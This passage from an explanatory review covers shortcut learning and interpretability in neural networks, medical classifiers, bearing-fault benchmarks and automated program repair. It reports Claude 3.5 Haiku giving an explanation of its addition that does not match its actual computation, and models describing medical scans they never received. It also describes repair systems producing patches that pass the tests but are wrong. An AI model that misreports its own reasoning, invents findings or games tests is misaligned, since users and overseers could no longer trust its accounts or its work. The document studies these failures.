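The poor result with linear probes depended on how the researchers had labelled the pieces. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same network and found that a linear probe can read the board if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

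The edits show that the network uses its internal board to predict moves, the task it was trained on, but not whether it would use that board for other tasks. The Othello networks studied by Vafa and colleagues, when learning new tasks, tended to treat different boards as the same if the boards allowed the same legal moves.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four of these models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It focuses on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and reports similar results for the other three.

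The researchers first looked for the relevant parts by running the model on one prompt and overwriting a component's activations with those from another, such as "21 + 17 =". If this moved the model towards the second prompt's answer, the component mattered. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such prompts. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

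Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. No single neuron computes 226 − 68, but their effects add up. Suppose, for illustration, that one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three.

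Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and could fit 91% of the most important neurons into their types of rule. To test this account, they removed all the neurons of one type, which lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Removing neurons of several types that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of unrelated neurons.

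The model's mistakes fit this picture too. Prompts that it got wrong had slightly more applicable rules than prompts that it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer a little less support in total. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the researchers followed the rules through training. The rules built up gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or that a general method was replacing them. In grokking on modular addition, by contrast, a general method replaced a memorised one.

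The input format may explain some of this. These models read a number such as 226 as one symbol, but the methods children learn need separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that reads each digit separately might calculate differently.

They also cite concurrent work that found a bag of heuristics in an Othello network. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the errors. This is compatible with the editing experiment, because the network still represents the board and uses that representation. It just works out who owns each piece with many local rules instead of one general rule for flipping. The network's design makes this more likely, since its eight layers can't replay a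 game of up to 60 moves one at a time.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and diagnoses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Such a trace describes the replacement model, so they tested whether it also held for the original by changing the corresponding activations there.

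For 36 + 59, the trace divided into two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other found the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace for that conversation contained the same two paths and no carrying.

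Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do sums through the adjustment of its parameters. The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, so readers would have no reason to suspect that the model had used a different method. Similarly, a model's account of how it made a diagnosis could be medically sound but unreliable as a description of what the model did.

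The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. For example, it helped predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule is as narrow as any in the bag of heuristics, but the model can use it in many settings.

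The preeclampsia trace that Queloz and Beckmann discuss comes from the same study. Pregnancy had the most influence on the features for preeclampsia, followed by blood pressure, while the headache and the other signs contributed much less. Features for bile disorders were also active, which explains why the model switched to a symptom of those disorders when the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features.

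The mechanism was less clear in another case, where the prompt described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model responded with a question about chest pain. The features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness, which makes medical sense. The response also depended on features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, but these received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart, but the researchers could not tell whether that was why the model produced the question. In general, they found that the model seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

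When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used both a real chain of steps and a shortcut. In the chain, it went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. But the trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

These case studies are selected successes. The method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The studies show that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied are no newer, so current models may add and diagnose differently.

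### Answers that do not depend on the picture

More recent work has used probes to look for one kind of shortcut. Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes answer confidently, as if they had seen a picture, when none was given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether this also happens when there is a picture, so that a model appears to look at a scan but would have given the same answer without it.

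The output alone can't show this, so they labelled answers indirectly. If a model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the picture, they labelled the answer a mirage. If the model said it couldn't answer when the picture was missing, they labelled its answer with the picture as genuine. They also reworded each question slightly to find pairs in which one wording led to a mirage and the other did not. The picture and the meaning of the question stayed the same within each pair, so a probe had fewer superficial cues to rely on.

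On questions about radiology images, linear probes distinguished the two kinds of answer with 75% accuracy in a 2-billion-parameter model and 72% in a 32-billion-parameter one. A simple classifier using only the answers' words reached 62% and 59%. Probes using the change in activations when the picture was added reached 97% and 96%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the picture.

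Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model works out the answer from the text. In the other, it forms something like a false picture and answers from that. Removing giveaway clues from the questions would help only with the first kind. Their main evidence is that the probes did better on radiology questions, which the text alone rarely answers, than on two other sets of questions. But the sets differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't edit any activations to see whether the answers changed, a test that was eventually done in the Othello work. They call the two kinds a hypothesis and say that their central claim "remains correlational".

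### From narrow rules to mechanisms

In both the circular method and the bag of heuristics, several parts each raise the scores of many answers, and the network picks the right answer because that answer gets the most support overall. For example, the frequency k = 14 can barely separate 17 from 25 on its own. Column addition, which is certainly an algorithm, also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums.

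These mechanisms differ mainly in how many cases their parts cover together. The five frequencies follow one formula that works for every pair of numbers, and the single-digit table combined with carrying works for numbers of any length. The rules in Llama3-8B have gaps, and a neuron that should respond to every even number may miss some. The mechanisms can be put on a scale from a separate memorised answer for every case to one rule for all cases. Nikankin and colleagues place their models "somewhere in the middle".

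Different parts of one network can be at different points on this scale, so it is too simple to ask whether the network as a whole has the mechanism. The Othello network represents the board accurately but updates it with a patchwork of rules, and Claude 3.5 Haiku links Dallas to Austin both through Texas and directly.

How far along the scale a network needs to be depends on the task. Nikankin and colleagues note that heuristics could reliably predict legal moves in a board game, where the squares and patterns are limited. They think no heuristic is likely to cover all possible results in arithmetic.

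Researchers can also easily place a network too low on the scale by analysing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) arranged the numbers differently. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the paper found that the networks use a few clean frequencies, much as networks do for addition. Relabelling the pieces had likewise made the Othello board easier to read.

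The heuristics in language models could conceivably be parts of a more regular method, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted neurons into categories that people find natural. Llama3-8B makes mistakes that a complete algorithm would not, so it can't contain a perfect method for arithmetic. But in general, an edit that changes the output exactly as a mechanism predicts is stronger evidence for that mechanism than a failure to find one is against it.

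## Diagnosis in medicine and machinery

Few hospitals or factories can trace the calculations inside a classifier. They judge it by its answers, so most evidence about shortcuts in diagnosis comes from testing classifiers on cases collected elsewhere, or changing one thing in a case and testing again. Some of the earliest clear evidence came from chest X-rays.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

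They measured performance by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because most of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai and most of the patients without pneumonia were at the NIH.

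A network can easily learn to tell the hospitals apart. One that the researchers trained to do so correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the pictures from both places. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

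To test whether networks use this cue, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Because this experiment intervened on the training data, its result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in the original comparison.

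The hospital cue had inflated the original score of 0.931, because it helped the network separate patients from different hospitals in the combined test. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score within either source of its training data. The Indiana scores are also imprecise, because only 39 of the pictures were labelled as pneumonia.

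The problem recurred on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers in a hurry often took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their other X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that networks trained this way were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from the same collections but much worse on those from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on text markers at the edges of the X-rays and on the patients' positions.

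A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model used a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set ended almost a year later, at the start of 2022, and by then the virus, the vaccines and the patient mix had all changed. The two scores can't show which of these changes mattered, or whether the model had used an artefact.

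### Colour patches beside skin lesions

Skin-cancer classifiers provide a more direct test because researchers can add the suspected shortcut to a picture or remove it. The shortcut is a coloured patch, a sticker placed on the skin to calibrate the camera's colours. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues used 21,804 pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, a public archive. Patches appeared in 46% of the pictures of benign lesions and none of the pictures of cancers. Two groups had already found that classifiers relied on these patches, and Nauta and colleagues measured how much.

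They trained a standard image classifier on the archive and then pasted patches into 361 test pictures of cancers, avoiding the lesions. The classifier detected 88.6% of the cancers before the change and 19.1% afterwards. The paper reports that 69.5% of the cancers first detected switched to benign, but the two detection rates imply that this is the share of all 361. The share of those first detected is 78%.

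In the reverse test, a second network painted skin over the patches in benign pictures. The classifier had correctly called 99.9% of these lesions benign with the patches, and it still got 78.8% right without them. It had therefore learned something about benign lesions as well as the shortcut. An average score does not show how a classifier combines the two, and in this case the patch could override the evidence of cancer.

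Removing the shortcut from the training data only partly solved the problem. Nauta and colleagues painted over every patch in the training pictures and trained the classifier again. Adding patches to pictures of cancers still lowered the detection rate, from 83.9% to 51.2%. The new classifier could not have learned to link patches with benign lesions, because its training pictures showed no patches. The researchers suggest that its answers were unreliable because the patches were unfamiliar.

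*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) misreports the 2021 result, saying that the classifier missed 68% of cancers when the patch was absent. The original figure is 69.5%, and it applies when a patch has been inserted. None of the archive's cancers had a patch, and the classifier detected most of them. The danger in a clinic arises if a nurse puts a calibration sticker beside a lesion before anyone knows whether it is cancer.

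Experiments by Le and colleagues support the original finding. They trained five image classifiers on the archive, and average accuracy on a test set with added patches was between 83% and 86%. On cancers with a patch, it was between 12% and 42%. They then retrained only the final layer of one network on a balanced set of examples. Accuracy on its worst group rose from 37% to 71%, while average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. The earlier layers contained enough information to recognise many more of the cancers with a patch, but the original final layer had given too much weight to the patch.

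### Medical questions with no picture

Newer models answer written questions about pictures, so a researcher can test them by leaving the picture out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025 this way: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the six question sets covered medicine or biology. The prompts didn't mention that the pictures were missing.

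Without the pictures, each model kept an average of 70–80% of its accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual question sets, with the medical sets at the upper end.

The models also described the missing pictures. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed, sent them without pictures to a wider group of models, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. On average, the models answered over 60% of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was no picture. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke on the left side of the brain, although it had received no scan.

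The invented findings tended towards serious illness. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including an ECG and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, which makes the test less fair, but something similar could happen if a patient's upload fails.

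### What the missing pictures show about the questions

The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. One of the medical sets, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes–no questions about radiology pictures, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 75% with the pictures would keep about two-thirds of that accuracy by guessing without them.

Guessing contributes less to a score when questions have more options. MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope pictures, each with five possible answers, so guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the pictures and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing leaves 41.5 and 23.8 points, so the model still kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy on questions that supposedly require a picture.

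The paper also claims that every model's accuracy without pictures was greater than the gain from adding them. Its counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA conflict with this. The model answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without pictures (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The counts come from a later part of the study and may belong to a separate run.

The strongest evidence that questions about medical images can be answered without the images comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model was released about nine months before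 the test, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

The wording and the answer options must therefore contain enough clues for a very high score, so a good result on ReXVQA can't show that a model reads X-rays. The result is much weaker evidence about radiologists, who had not practised on 100,000 questions written in the same style.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a question set by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the picture. For MicroVQA, this removed 77% of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining 240 questions, and the other two models' accuracy fell to 22–23%.

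These low scores understate the models' ability to interpret pictures because of how the questions were selected. Three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one right answer on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so many good questions are removed by luck. On the questions that remain, all three models chose a wrong answer from the text alone. If the text misleads a model, it may still do so when the picture is present, which would explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved in the cleaning.

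### What they show about the models

The models often answered questions about scans they had not been given, which is clearly a failing of the models themselves. A doctor would ask for the missing scan. A hospital's software could pass such an answer on without anyone noticing. The researchers found that this happened less often in the companies' ordinary chat products than when programs called the models directly. Adding a line that said there was one attachment removed most of the difference.

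The models also appear to have learned patterns specific to particular question sets. Including a set's name in the prompt improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when it was given no pictures. Asadi and colleagues suggest that training data from the internet included similar questions or the test questions themselves.

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three question sets they tried. They propose that the model works in two ways, and draws on more hidden clues when the prompt implies that there is a picture. They didn't examine its activations, so this remains a guess. The extra instruction may instead have made the model more cautious.

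None of this shows that models ignore pictures when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does. Adding the pictures raised GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA by almost 18 points, which is hard to explain unless it used some of them. A model might also be able to answer the same question from either the text or the picture, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku could reach the answer "Austin" from "Dallas" in two ways.

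To test this more directly, researchers could keep the question and swap the picture for one with a different correct answer.

### The same bearing in training and testing

One practical advantage of studying diagnosis in machines rather than patients is that engineers can damage machines on purpose. Much research on machine faults concerns bearings, in which balls roll between an inner ring on a turning shaft and an outer ring fixed to the machine. If either ring has a pit, each ball that rolls over it causes a small knock.

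The mechanism is well understood. For a simple bearing with n balls of diameter d whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, on a shaft that turns f times a second, the number of knocks per second is

outer ring: (nf/2)(1 − d/D),

inner ring: (nf/2)(1 + d/D).

If a bearing has 9 balls, each one-fifth as wide as the circle through their centers, and its shaft turns 30 times a second, a pit in the outer ring produces 108 knocks a second and a pit in the inner ring produces 162. The formulas behind these figures work for any bearing of this type whose dimensions are known. A network trained on vibration recordings could learn something equivalent, but it could also learn the sound of each individual bearing.

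The most widely used recordings come from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. Researchers there cut pits of different sizes into bearings, fitted each bearing to a motor, and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads. Later users usually cut the recordings into thousands of short examples, but a typical selection includes only 18 faulty bearings, one for each combination of fault type, pit size and end of the motor, plus one healthy pair.

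This makes the training set much smaller than it looks. The sample-size formulas for learning assume independent examples, but a hundred segments from one bearing are closer to one example than to a hundred. One recent selection from a similar collection at Paderborn University in Germany has 880 training recordings from only 11 bearings.

If a researcher divides the segments at random, nearly every bearing appears in both training and testing, so a classifier can do well by identifying the bearing and returning its label. Dividing by load doesn't prevent this, because CWRU ran the same bearings at every load. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, report that Hendriks and colleagues kept the faulty bearings separate by training on one pit size and testing on the others. Accuracy over seven classes was 53%,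 compared with 95% when they divided the data by load. Rosa, Braga and Silva also cite a study by Abburi and colleagues in which the accuracy of a simple statistical classifier fell from 85.8% to 69.5%.

These drops have more than one possible cause. Testing on a new pit size is harder than testing on a new bearing with a familiar pit size, and a factory would normally train on several sizes. Keeping some bearings for testing also leaves fewer for training. However, both studies had to use recordings of the one healthy pair for training and testing, so even the lower scores were probably too high.

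Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, separated these causes by training a model once and testing it both on new recordings of the training bearings and on recordings of other bearings. Both tests used the same model, so the number of training bearings can't explain a difference in its scores.

They first showed the effect in a simulation with 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Each bearing had three noisy measurements that indicated whether it was faulty, and a much stronger signal unique to that bearing. The best possible accuracy on a new bearing was 90.3%. Two kinds of classifier exceeded that limit on the training bearings, which they could do only by recognising individual bearings.

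A small decision tree did better than logistic regression on new bearings whenever training had included at least four bearings, but logistic regression scored higher on the flawed test. Logistic regression can give a separate weight to every bearing's signal, while the tree, limited to three questions in a row, couldn't memorise many bearings and so had to use the measurements that indicated a fault. Adding more training bearings improved both classifiers on new bearings and narrowed the gap between their results on familiar and new ones.

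On the real recordings from Paderborn, Vieira and colleagues found that every data split that allowed the same bearing in both the training and test sets inflated the results, in some cases to almost 100%. They also could not reproduce strong results that other researchers had reported with properly separated bearings, including 98.3% in the paper that introduced the dataset. That leaves some doubt about how well a classifier trained on so few bearings can do.

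The flawed method remains common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided the data at random, nine divided it by conditions such as load, and one gave no details. All but one reported results of at least 97%. None of these figures measures how the classifier would perform after a mechanic fits a new bearing, which is what would matter in a factory.

Collecting data differently can weaken the shortcut. The University of Ottawa recorded each of 20 bearings when it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so recognising a bearing does not help a model decide whether it is damaged. But each bearing had only one type of damage, so recognising it still reveals the type, and researchers still need to keep the test bearings separate from the training bearings.

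A classifier based on the known mechanism is not always the best one. Vieira and colleagues compared deep networks with simpler methods that used, among other things, the strength of vibration at the calculated knock rates. Which approach did better depended on the dataset. Calculated rates are a good cue when the fault produces clean, regular knocks, but real vibration also contains noise from the rest of the machine.

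### When an accurate prediction leads to a bad decision

In all these cases, a test on suitable new data would reveal the problem. But some predictors are accurate on new patients and would still harm them. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, which comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

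The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned readable rules from the same records, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

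An invented example shows what would happen if a hospital acted on the rule. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 6% die with intensive care, but 30% would die at home. The records show only the 6% death rate because the hospital sent none of the patients with asthma home. A model that predicts a 6% risk for them is correct under the current policy. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the patients with asthma lose the intensive care that kept their death rate at 6%, and five times as many of them die.

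More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would also lack untreated patients with asthma. A doctor knows that the prediction depends on intensive care because she knows why these patients received it.

The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network because they could inspect it. The network had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, which they could have corrected for, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later used a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus some for pairs of factors, so that doctors can inspect and change the curve for asthma. It was about as accurate as the best black-box models on the pneumonia data. The method still depends on a doctor recognising that a curve is misleading, which is easy for asthma but harder for a less familiar factor.

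X-rays can show the effects of treatment too. A collapsed lung often requires a chest tube to drain air, and Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH X-rays labelled with a collapsed lung show these tubes. A classifier could learn to detect the tube, and would then miss patients in the emergency department, who haven't yet been treated and most need the diagnosis.

### What different studies can detect

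A classifier that detects chest tubes would get different results in each kind of study. It would do well on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or pictures with known answers) if enough of the pictures showed treated patients. Repeating a benchmark takes little time or money, and researchers can edit the pictures to test whether a particular cue matters. But someone must first suspect the tube, as Nauta and colleagues suspected the patches.

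The classifier might also pass external validation, which means testing on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. This can expose cues that differ between hospitals, such as the metal tokens, even if nobody thought of them beforehand, but it doesn't expose cues common to all hospitals, such as chest tubes for collapsed lungs. The pneumonia model would pass for the same reason at any hospital that gave intensive care to patients with asthma.

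A model's results at another hospital can also differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Zech and colleagues note that a model could even do better there, for instance if the new hospital's labels were more careful or its cases more clear-cut. In their own data, pictures from Mount Sinai were labeled positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the classifier and compares their outcomes. In an emergency department, it could reveal that the tube detector was missing untreated patients. It could also reveal the harm from sending patients with asthma home, though ideally someone would stop that sooner. The trial measures the effect of using the classifier and doesn't require anyone to know how it works.

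### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of such a classifier in cancer screening is MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. Half the women had ordinary Swedish screening, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. For the other half, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists examined those with a score of 10, and one examined the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

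Screening with the software found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, without it. The share of women who were called back but did not have cancer was almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%. The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with the software.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next appointment. A screening method that misses fewer dangerous tumours should lead to fewer of these. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

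That is a reduction of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 35% to an increase of 18%. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. It therefore shows that screening with the software was not much worse on this measure, while taking far less of the radiologists' time, but it doesn't show that the software prevents interval cancers. Screening with the software did detect 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8% without it.

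These results are good, but nobody has shown that the classifier understands breast cancer. It may use shortcuts, which the trial wasn't designed to find. The task also suited a predictor that doesn't model the underlying mechanism, because the software sorted mammograms from a stable screening programme, a radiologist looked at every image, and further tests confirmed or ruled out cancer before anyone received treatment.

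MASAI's results apply to the arrangement it tested, which was one software system with one make of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. The trial did not test what happens when a clinic uses a different machine or lets the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. Trials are also slow. The last women joined in 2022 and the results on interval cancers came out in 2026, by which time the manufacturer may have replaced the version tested.

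## Software repair and fault tracing

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, whatever score the software gave it. Checking a software repair can take much less work, because most programs come with tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A repair system can therefore try fixes it cannot explain and keep one that passes.

### Repair by trial

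Three features of software make it practical for a model to repair bugs without understanding the underlying mechanism. Many bugs are familiar mistakes, such as a missing check for an empty value, so a fix that worked in one program often works in another. The necessary edit is often small, sometimes a single word in a very large program. And a failed attempt wastes only a few seconds of computing.

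The invented function below should return the highest of a list of temperatures.

```python
def warmest(temps):
    best = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > best: best = t
    return best
```

It has two tests. For 3, 7 and 5 it should return 7, and it does. For −4, −2 and −9 it should return −2, but it returns 0.

A repair system works in a loop. It first locates suspicious code. The failing test returned 0, and only the second line contains a 0, so the system might start there or with the comparison in the fourth line. Next, it makes an edit, such as changing the 0 to a 1 or the > to a <, and runs both tests. Neither edit passes both, so the system tries another.

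If the system changes the fourth line to `if t > best or best == 0: best = t`, both tests pass. But for the temperatures 0 and −5, the function now returns −5, because it treats the real reading of 0 as if no reading had been checked yet. The original program got this case right. If the system instead changes the second line to `best = temps[0]`, the comparison starts from the first reading. Both tests pass, and the function gives the right answer for every non-empty list.

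Both edits are plausible patches, meaning they pass the available tests. Only the second is a correct patch, one that makes the program do what it is meant to do. A third test using 0 and −5 would distinguish them. Correctness can also depend on intentions that nobody wrote down. For an empty list, the original function returned 0, while the second patch crashes. Which is better depends on how the rest of the program uses the result.

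A programmer who understood the bug would say that the function wrongly assumes at least one temperature is above zero, but the repair loop worked without that explanation. Starting from the first item is also a common fix for such functions, so a system trained on enough code could propose it on the first attempt.

The chance that a passing patch is correct depends on both the tests and the edits the system tries. Suppose one wrong edit in 1,000 passes the tests. A system that tries 10,000 edits, only one of them correct, will find about ten wrong patches that pass and one correct one. Suppose another system has learned what programmers' fixes usually look like, and 20% of its proposals are correct. Its wrong proposals are harder to catch, so 5% of them pass, which is 4% of all its proposals. Five in six of its passing patches are therefore correct. The second system does better because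 it has a better inductive bias, which it can have without any explanation of the particular bug.

Early systems were closer to the first case. GenProg, published in 2012, made variants of a program by deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the program, and favoured the variants that passed more tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. The great majority were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes and no test requires it to work, removing it stops the crash and lets the program pass the tests.

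### What three models knew about 832 bugs

A language model can explain each patch it writes, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the patch, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added numbers did not match how it calculated the sum. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about bugs, using questions whose answers a computer could check.

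The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs with the developers' own fixes and tests. Each model had one attempt per task, with no tools and no way to run the tests, so it couldn't use the loop described above. But the researchers gave it the functions that the developers had changed, which greatly narrowed down where the bug could be.

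In the simplest setting, the model received only those functions and had to repair them. In the other three, it also received tests and had to answer a question about the bug:

- Which of the relevant tests expose the bug by failing?
- Which lines of code run during the exposing tests, both before and after the model's own patch?
- What further test would fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one?

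The table gives the share of bugs for which the patch passed all the developers' tests.

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions only | 21.4% | 21.0% | 26.3% |
| Identify the exposing tests | 26.7% | 37.7% | 45.4% |
| Predict which lines run | 37.0% | 48.4% | 55.9% |
| Write a new test | 35.2% | 37.3% | 46.5% |

These rates are weak evidence of what a model can do when it can run tests. ChatRepair, an earlier system that gives test results back to a language model, repaired 162 of 337 Defects4J bugs.

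The first row is the most surprising. The models had no bug report or failing test to indicate what was wrong, yet they produced a passing patch for more than a fifth of the bugs. Some of the faulty code probably differed noticeably from the many similar examples in their training data. That data may also have included some of the fixes, since Defects4J dates from 2014 and takes its bugs from public projects.

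In the last two rows, the models received the same functions and the same exposing tests. They analysed the faulty program before writing the patch when predicting which lines run, but wrote the patch first when writing a new test. Pass rates were higher when the analysis came first, by 9 points for GPT-5, 11 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude. This suggests that working out what a program does helps a model to repair it. But spending longer on the code before writing a patch might help just as much, and the researchers collected only one response per task.

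Claude identified exactly the right set of exposing tests for 23.0% of the bugs, DeepSeek-R1 for 33.2% and GPT-5 for 40.9%. The other lists left out exposing tests, included tests unrelated to the bug, or both. When predicting which lines run, the models had the most trouble with branches, where a condition determines which of two pieces of code runs. Branches were involved in 39 of the 44 worst predictions that the researchers examined.

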